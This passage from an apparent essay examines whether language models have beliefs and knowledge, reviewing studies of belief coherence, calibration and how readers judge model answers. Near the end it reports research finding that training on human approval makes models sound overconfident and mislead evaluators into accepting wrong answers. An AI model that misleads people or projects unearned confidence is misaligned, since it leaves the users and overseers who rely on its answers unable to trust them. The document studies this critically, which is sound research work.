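An early paper, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, found that the models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical were largely inaccurate and leaned towards "yes". It took this as evidence against humanlike language abilities.

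The usual reply uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A tired or distracted person may fail at something they can do, and a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. The standard example is miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which may reach the network as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight, which has little bearing on whether someone can count.

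Someone could use this reply to excuse any failure, so it needs a test. If the model miscounts letters because of how the software splits up words, it should count correctly when someone types the letters with spaces between them, and if it still fails, the explanation is wrong.

People also make mistakes that seem to show a complete lack of understanding. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Early or small models often did the same. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly a man. The researchers think the familiar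 question triggers a learned answer too quickly, as in the Moses question.

The comparison shows that someone can recall an answer carelessly and still be able to reason, but it doesn't show that a model can reason. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that people may be less vulnerable than models to the altered riddle. It is also hard to decide what would count as a fair new test. Developers rarely publish their training data, and a model that has met a puzzle many times may solve a version with different names without understanding either. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics should be able to explain how different a new version must be, which is difficult because practice and wording affect people's scores too.

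A single failure is therefore weak evidence. Asking about the same thing in several ways, and giving credit only when all the answers are right, is more informative. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports such a test, with questions about what people believe and versions that all require the same reasoning. In 2023, GPT-4 had the highest score on this strict measure, 12.3. GPT-5.5 has since scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60. People scored 87.5 and did almost equally well on every version, while the models got some versions right and others wrong.

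GPT-4's score fits the story of the student who memorised answers. GPT-5.5's score is harder to classify because it is much closer to the human score than to GPT-4's. The argument from unreliable performance has weakened as models have improved. Measuring how well a model's answers fit together is more useful than giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether they do.

### One number behind sixteen answers

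Interpretationists use beliefs to predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well this works for nine models. They tried to summarise a model's view of a case as one number, its degree of belief, and predict from it how the model would answer other questions about the case.

The cases came from three areas, with 500 in each. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read descriptions of two versions of a social science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

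Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each case. One asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and two asked the model to choose from five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the decision entirely to the model, and the other 12 gave it a standard to apply. There were four standards, each stated in three ways, as a minimum probability for acting, as a bet, and as how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other.

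To see why the three presentations are equivalent, consider a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. A model that gives the disease a probability of 60% should accept, because its average gain would be

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points.

A bet that wins r points or loses 1 breaks even when the probability of winning is 1/(r + 1), which is one third when r is 2. Telling the model to screen anyone whose probability of being sick is at least one third sets the same standard. So does telling it that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The study used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which correspond to probabilities of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

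Smolin and Wilder write z for the model's degree of belief in a case, from 0 to 1. For each decision prompt j, they assume that

log(Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼ log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0,

where Pⱼ is the probability that the model chooses to act, for instance by screening the patient or accepting the bet. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and stay the same from case to case, while z belongs to the case and stays the same from prompt to prompt. The point at which the model is equally likely to act or not depends on both αⱼ and βⱼ, and βⱼ controls how sharply its behaviour changes around that point.

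For example, suppose the tipping point is 20%. With βⱼ = 4, the model acts about 4% of the time when z is 0.1 and about 90% of the time when z is 0.3, which is close to following a rule. With βⱼ = 0.5, it acts about 40% and 57% of the time, so its degree of belief makes little difference to what it does.

Smolin and Wilder require βⱼ to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act. Without a restriction to some simple relationship like this, a single number could encode anything, given a complicated enough code. Smolin and Wilder also require the model's stated probability to equal z on average, though individual answers may vary around it.

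They estimated the numbers for each prompt from some of the cases and tested the result on others. For each new case, they worked out z from the three answers about likelihood alone, then used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the answers about likelihood from the decisions. Their main measure, concordance, is roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model's answers to them differed, so guessing would score 0.5.

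Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the results broadly followed the models' ranking on a general index of ability. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions, and neither did allowing more complicated relationships between z and the answers.

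In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted kinds of decision that they had left out when fitting the equation. For example, they used bets and minimum probabilities to predict answers about costs, or two of the subject areas to predict the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for the others. This is the study's most impressive result, because merely finding regularities in a model's answers to bets gives no reason to expect the same regularities elsewhere.

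### Refusing a good bet

A model that gives a probability of 60% and then refuses the bet in the example seems to contradict itself. The less capable models often did something like this, and needed a higher degree of belief to place a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Some people do the same because they dislike risk, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it is irrational.

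Suppose a model's tipping point is 70%, so that it refuses a bet whenever its degree of belief is lower and accepts whenever it is higher. It passes up good bets, but anyone who knows its degree of belief can predict its choice every time. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. Of the three models whose tipping points they plot, the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the standards in the instructions. Differences between the three presentations largely disappeared in the strongest models.

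A sceptic about model beliefs might say that this test is too easy. A hospital's risk calculator could work out the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age and blood pressure, compare it with whatever threshold the doctor entered, and display "screen" or "do not screen". It would do extremely well on all the kidney prompts, but few people would say it believed the patient was ill. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

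The best models gave coherent answers about patients, games and experiments, whereas a calculator covers only one subject. But the study tested only whether a model's answers about one unknown fit together. A knower's beliefs should also fit together across different facts, and the new results provide little evidence about that. For example, one of the study's Werewolf transcripts has two werewolves and six living players whose roles the reader does not know. A model could give each of the six a 60% chance of being a werewolf, which implies 3.6 werewolves on average, and still answer all 16 prompts about any one of them consistently. Earlier studies cited by Smolin and Wilder found that models' stated probabilities do break the rules of probability.

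The tests were also limited to questions with two possible answers and decisions that required a single choice, unlike the long tasks that many assistants now carry out. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 answers had the required format, which excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Concordance compares a model's answers with one another, not with the truth, so a model with thoroughly false beliefs could score very well.

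*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* had earlier treated the probability a model gives to one missing word as its degree of belief in a statement, and found that these numbers did not fully follow the rules of probability. Treating a single output as the belief makes every slip look like a change in belief. Smolin and Wilder's approach is better in this respect because it treats each answer as imperfect evidence of something underlying them all.

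### Beliefs that form during an answer

Each prompt told the model to reason before answering, so the model may have formed its view of the patient or player while it was answering. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case without committing to a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece.

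Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to one case depended on which reasoning preceded the answer. Because the program draws tokens at random, two users could show the same transcript to the same model and get different arguments, and so different answers about whether Jamie is a werewolf.

If the trained network had a single view of Jamie, the observer should predict its answers equally well using answers from any line of reasoning. Predictions usually improved, sometimes a lot, when the observer used answers from the same line of reasoning. This favours the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, as the believer. But answers from a different line of reasoning still helped somewhat, so the instances have views in common, presumably because they share a network and have read the same transcript. It is therefore reasonable to ascribe a rough opinion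 to the model and a more exact one to the instance.

Alice's question about the location of Burundi is different, because a model doesn't have to weigh evidence in a transcript to answer it, and the answers may vary much less between instances. Smolin and Wilder did not test facts of this kind, so their results are better evidence about judgements that a model reaches by reasoning than about information it has stored.

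### "Do I believe that?"

If Alice tells BOT that she believes Burundi is north of Rwanda and then asks what she believes, BOT should answer that she believes it is north, whether or not it is. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford tested 24 models on questions about beliefs, knowledge and facts. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results for about 13,000 questions.

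The newer models, released from May 2024 onwards, judged whether statements were true with about 91% accuracy. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a belief the user stated in the first person if it was false than if it was true. For older models, the figure was 38.6%. The models corrected the false belief instead of confirming that the user held it.

Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) says the findings reveal "fundamental gaps" in how models understand human perspective. That seems too strong, because the newer models handled third-person beliefs well. When the sentence began "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. A model with no grasp of false belief would have trouble with Mary too. The models' answers about Mary and about the user don't fit together, but the more likely explanation is that being addressed by a mistaken user somehow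 interferes with an ability they have.

A study from August 2026 supports this explanation. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten openly available models 1,000 statements from the same benchmark, half of them false, with 18 expressions in place of "I believe". For each expression, they compared how often models confirmed the user's attitude towards true and false statements. A positive gap means that the models did better with true ones:

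| Expression | Gap between true and false statements |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember" | +50 points |
| "I am certain" | +49 points |
| "I believe" | +28 points |
| "I seriously doubt" | −14 points |

When users put their confidence at a figure from 0% to 80%, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time and typically more than 90%. But when users claimed to be 100% confident, accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model.

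Nguyen and Salim think the models confuse checking whether the statement is true with confirming that the user believes it. They had another model sort the written reasoning by its main strategy, and about 43% of the sample was mainly fact-checking. When the statement was false, answers that followed fact-checking were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. This gap might arise because fact-checking is more common with difficult prompts, so they also changed the instructions. For four expressions of positive belief, such as "I think", accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% when they told the models not to fact-check, and fell to 37% when they told the models to do it.

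The change in accuracy is good evidence that the models can do the task, but it is incomplete because the instruction specifies which reading of the question to avoid, and even with this help the models were wrong about one time in five. Nguyen and Salim also tried to weaken the statement's influence inside the network while it generated the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false statements from 59% to 71% and only slightly reduced the model's ability to check facts, but most of the other models improved little or not at all.

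The result for "I seriously doubt" suggests a slightly different account of the confusion. If a model only answered whether the statement was true, it would reply "yes" to a user who doubted a true statement, and this would be correct because the user does doubt it. The models should then have done better with true statements, but they did worse, as if they were answering whether the user was *right*. On this account, the models tend to deny that a mistaken user has the attitude, whether the user believes a falsehood or doubts a truth.

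Phrasing affects people too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 openly available models on stories in which a character may have a false belief about where something is. People and models were both more likely to attribute a false belief to the character when the text used "John thinks" than when it described where John looks. Only 34% of the models responded to what the story implied about John's knowledge. So sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that someone lacks an understanding of belief, though a gap that runs from +50 to −14 points is a serious practical problem.

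All these tests concern how models interpret other people's beliefs. A dog can know a fact without being able to describe anyone's state of mind, so a model that failed every question about Mary could still know where Burundi is. The results matter more for the larger claim that a chatbot is a conversational partner who keeps track of what Alice thinks.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

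The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves of the sentence can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. According to the usual explanation, someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, and this speaker then denies having that belief. The same words aren't odd when a student reads them aloud from a worksheet, because the student isn't vouching for them.

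Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise this. They built sentences from 200 simple statements, such as one about a side gate being closed, and asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker to say them. Overall, the models found Moore's kind of sentence less sensible than an ordinary one but more sensible than an outright contradiction, as people do. Paraphrasing the sentence did not generally make it more acceptable to them.

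When Robin read the statement from a worksheet in the story and then added that she didn't believe it, the models accepted the sentence much more often. With reasoning on, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence. The worksheet made no such difference to "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin wasn't reading the first half. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was making an assertion, not only to the words.

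Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about what Robin would say. As a speaker, each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in 12 situations. As a listener, it rated how likely each situation was after Robin had said a sentence. A listener who reasons about speakers should consider only situations in which the speaker might have said that sentence.

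In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. As speakers, most of the models ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" and had Robin say that the skywalk was not safe. As listeners, many of the same models treated the ruled-out sentence as one Robin might have said. Reasoning made this mismatch between speaking and listening more common in each family of models, with rates between 27% and 58%. The written reasoning of Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models apply a rule they have learned about Moore's paradox instead of working out what Robin could be thinking.

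That conclusion is plausible, since philosophers have written a great deal about Moore's sentence and models will have trained on some of it. But the skywalk results are less damaging than they look. On the analysis that Zheng and colleagues favour, Robin can properly say the sentence, because she has evidence for the first half and is honest in the second. By that standard, the models judged correctly as listeners but not as speakers. The experiment also compares each model only with itself, and people who know about the paradox might be just as inconsistent between the two roles. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

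The study tests how models interpret Robin's assertions, but Moore's point also applies to a chatbot's own. Suppose BOT tells Alice that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, and when she asks whether it believes this, replies that language models have no beliefs. If Bob did that, Alice wouldn't know what to make of him. A deflationist can easily explain BOT's denial, because on that view nobody asserted anything. An interpretationist would point out that BOT still plans routes through Burundi, and would treat the denial as a sentence that developers trained the model to produce. The denial alone doesn't show which of them is right, and neither would a confident claim to have beliefs.

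### How well models judge their own answers

Knowers often have some idea of the limits of their knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that those answers were right. Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. These predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

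A 2025 study led by Trent Cash had less favourable results for finished chatbots. It asked people and four chatbots to predict how well they would do on a task, and afterwards to estimate how well they had done. The tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and identifying sketches in a game. According to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both groups started out overconfident and had fairly similar success rates. In Cash's illustration, people who had expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16 afterwards. The chatbots did not lower their estimates in this way and, if anything, became more overconfident.

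Google's Gemini was the most extreme case. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the sketches, about as many as people did.

The data came from successive models over two years, so the fault was not peculiar to one version, but all of those models are now old. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence. The study deliberately used questions about future events and ambiguous drawings, which a search could not settle. Its results show that the chatbots judged their own performance poorly on difficult tasks, but give little reason to doubt that a chatbot knows simple facts. In Sosa's terms, they count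 against reflective knowledge, which requires a sound view of one's own competence, but not against animal knowledge.

A model's stated confidence might also fail to match what it does. Smolin and Wilder cite a 2025 paper by Arka Pal and colleagues that found such a mismatch, but their own results suggest that the problem is much smaller in the most capable models. For the best of these, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power they could get from all the model's other answers together, though it was a significantly worse guide for weak models.

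But a model can act in accordance with its confidence even when that confidence is badly wrong. Suppose a model gives every answer a 90% probability of being right, but only half are. It accepts a bet on each answer that wins 1 point if the answer is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, since at 90% the average gain would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points. It actually loses an average of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 points. Its words and actions fit together, and an interpretationist could reasonably say that it believes what it tells us. But because it gives every answer the same probability, we can't use its confidence to tell the answers it knows from the ones it has made up.

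## How well people can tell what a model knows

When Alice reads that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, she sees only the sentence, and perhaps an explanation, not the probability that the network gave "Burundi". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can judge an answer's reliability from such text.

### Judging an answer from its explanation

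The researchers asked 301 people in the United States to judge 40 answers each from language models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, had answered trivia questions. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most of them knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to check the answers themselves.

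Steyvers and colleagues also measured each model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. For trivia, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

They scored models and readers in two ways. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by the confidence they received, then compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

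ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in group m − share right in group m|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The other score, *AUC* (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie usually counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

Suppose Alice judges ten of BOT's answers. She gives five of them 90% confidence, and three of these are right. She gives the other five 60%, and two are right. Her calibration error is

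0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.25.

Matching each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones makes 25 pairs. She is more confident in the right answer in 9 pairs and equally confident in both answers in 12. Counting each tie as half, her AUC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. If someone warned her that chatbots make mistakes and she took 25 points off every estimate, her calibration error would fall to 0.05. Her AUC would still be 0.60, because she would be no better at telling which answers to doubt.

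Readers in the study did about as well as Alice:

| Model and score | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
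| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The networks' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers of the explanations could, so the explanations left out useful information. Readers who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not do noticeably better than other readers.

Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time on a larger sample of trivia questions, where the same level of trust would have been more reasonable. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, since someone who trusts every answer too much can still trust right answers more than wrong ones.

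### Length and wording

In Bower and colleagues' experiment, readers judged people's knowledge better when they saw more of what those people had written, but more text from a model did not help in the same way. For 179 of the 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths, each worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but they were not really any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest).

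Readers trusted answers worded "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The researchers therefore estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's measured confidence. They did this by going back to the judgements they had already collected and keeping only those in which the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Readers' AUC rose and their calibration error fell for all three models (last column of the table).

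The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than in the table, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations averaged an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations. Matched wording helped participants tell when to doubt the model, but it didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

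In an announcement from UC Irvine, Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". On the model's side, the study measured a set of probabilities. A deflationist can accept all the figures and say that the network contains a useful signal about its own output, but the text doesn't convey it. An interpretationist might call the same signal a degree of belief. The results would be the same on either view, so they can't settle whether models know things.

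### Newer models

All three models are now old, but models' measured confidence is still about as informative as theirs was. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's simulation, with an AUC of 0.71, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

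A model's stated confidence may be much less informative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on an unusual task involving an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Timing can matter too. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence about mathematics problems had an AUC of 0.50 (chance level) before it answered and 0.79 afterwards. Asking a chatbot whether it will be able to solve a problem may therefore tell the user very little.

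Newer studies of readers use different tasks, so none is a direct repeat with a current leading model. The closest is by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed 125 high school graduates answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The 25 people in each group saw different material with the answers:

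| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |

These figures show that a fluent argument is weak evidence that an answer is right. Before reading anything, a participant should have given each answer a 50% chance of being right. If an argument for an answer convinced them, that chance rose only to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.58), or about 56%. Being convinced is evidence only to the extent that arguments for right answers convince people more often than arguments for wrong ones, and a model can argue persuasively for either.

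Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Their results support this conclusion better for one-sided arguments than for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so chance could easily explain a difference of six or seven points in accuracy. The finding that people judged poorly in every group is more secure than the ranking of the groups.

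Participants were also poor at judging which text showed how the model had reached its answer. They called the full reasoning helpful for this in 57% of cases and the one-sided argument in 83%, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) suggests another problem, that people shown an AI's reasoning make less use of what only they know. The reasoning in that study came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the longer version a model had rewritten it as three first-person reasons, to sound like someone thinking in the moment.

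The effect of a confident tone seems to depend on the subject. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by a model, about an image and a short scenario, with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had planted mistakes in some of the reasoning. Participants noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of missing steps, and 15.5% reported a mistake in sound reasoning. Confident wording made them less likely to report a mistake, but didn't change how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. Wording had a strong effect on trust in Steyvers and colleagues' study, probably because few participants there could answer the physics questions without help, whereas people have their own views about right and wrong.

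How often a confident answer is wrong also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include expressions of certainty or doubt in their answers. When GPT-4o used a strong expression such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 18% in Mandarin, and 15% on average across five languages. Bilingual participants then saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies that opened with a strong expression about 65% of the time.

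Using 65% of answers that are correct about 85% of the time isn't obviously excessive, though the title calls it overreliance. The greater problem is that the expressions are such a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and two Llama models were no more accurate. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but participants took less notice of hedges in Japanese. Developers who wanted to match wording to confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues propose, would therefore have to test the phrases in each language.

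### From one right answer to the next

After BOT answers a question about Burundi correctly, Alice may trust it about Kenya, or even about a contract. People often judge one another this way. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of expecting a friend who is finicky about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too. Dubourg and colleagues found that such guesses work for people because someone who knows the rare facts about a subject usually knows the common ones.

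In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people making such guesses about models. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions didn't lead participants to change their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would and to predict how people would react.

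BERT predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer but only 32% of the time after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour would be more likely to lower their confidence about a hard chemistry question than a right answer would be to raise it. This is sensible with people, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one. With a model, the same reasoning could lead a user to distrust good legal advice because the chatbot had miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

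People also expected too much. After Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly, participants were more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It tracked players swapping positions in one football match but failed on an almost identical problem. It answered a question about Hume's theory of morality but failed to identify stabbing someone, rather than taking away a child's games for skipping school, as clearly wrong.

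A more capable model can do worse in practice if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic gives it just the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. A user who concludes that the second can do any mathematics gives it all 300, and it gets 67% right.

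To see how far this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's expectations, as BERT predicted them, with the performance of eight models. They scored each expectation as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence that it will be right, and α sets how much a mistake matters. Someone with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. Once the researchers had scaled the average scores to lie between 0 and 1, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

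Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because all eight scores at the 99% threshold were between 0.379 and 0.392, and people formed their expectations after seeing a single answer, not after months of use. The mismatched pairs are more convincing. A network learns from text at every level of difficulty, so it may do well on a hard question that appears often in that text and badly on an easy one in unfamiliar words. These models are old too, but GPT-5.5's uneven results on reworded questions about belief suggest that the problem remains in a milder form.

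### Whether training rewards a confident tone

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that chatbots don't match their wording to their confidence because they are trained on human ratings, and raters reward confident answers over "I don't know". One of its examples is a chatbot that estimates when a package will arrive without access to any shipping data.

DeVilling also points out that good calibration helps readers only if it shows in the text. A model might assign a probability of 60% to its answer about the first practical steam engine, and be right about 60% of the time in such cases, but still state flatly that Thomas Newcomen invented the engine in 1712. But the paper supports its claim about training with arguments and anecdotes, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

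*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models trained on human ratings used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while versions without this training did the opposite. The paper also describes a test of a reward model, a program that learns to predict human ratings and then scores outputs during training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The human ratings were biased against doubt but not in favour of emphatic certainty.

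Training on ratings therefore seems to discourage hedging more than it encourages emphasis, which makes a plain statement like "It's Burundi" the safest style. This is still a problem for readers because, as Rathi and colleagues note, people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

Studies of numerical confidence have found similar evidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), every reward model tested scored answers higher when they stated high confidence, and language models stated higher confidence after training on human feedback. Xie and colleagues (2026), cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training to maximise a reward produces overconfidence.

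Training on approval can also make wrong answers harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human evaluators' error rate on a question-answering task rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after such training. Evaluators approved of the answers more, but the answers were not necessarily more accurate. With a better reward, the model misled evaluators far less often and gave more correct answers. DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence on the reward is therefore too strong. The danger is greatest when raters can't check an answer, because raters who can check have a reason to mark a false one down.

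Steyvers and colleagues suggest that human ratings may not be the only cause. Once a model has produced an answer, the text that follows may tend to support it, as with "Leeds" for the obscure botanist, much as people grow more attached to an option after choosing it. That doesn't explain why models hedge less after training on human ratings, so both causes may contribute.

Developers could help show how much each contributes by publishing calibration results from before and after this training. OpenAI reported the effect of human feedback on GPT-4's calibration, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no calibration results in the recent developer reports it examined.
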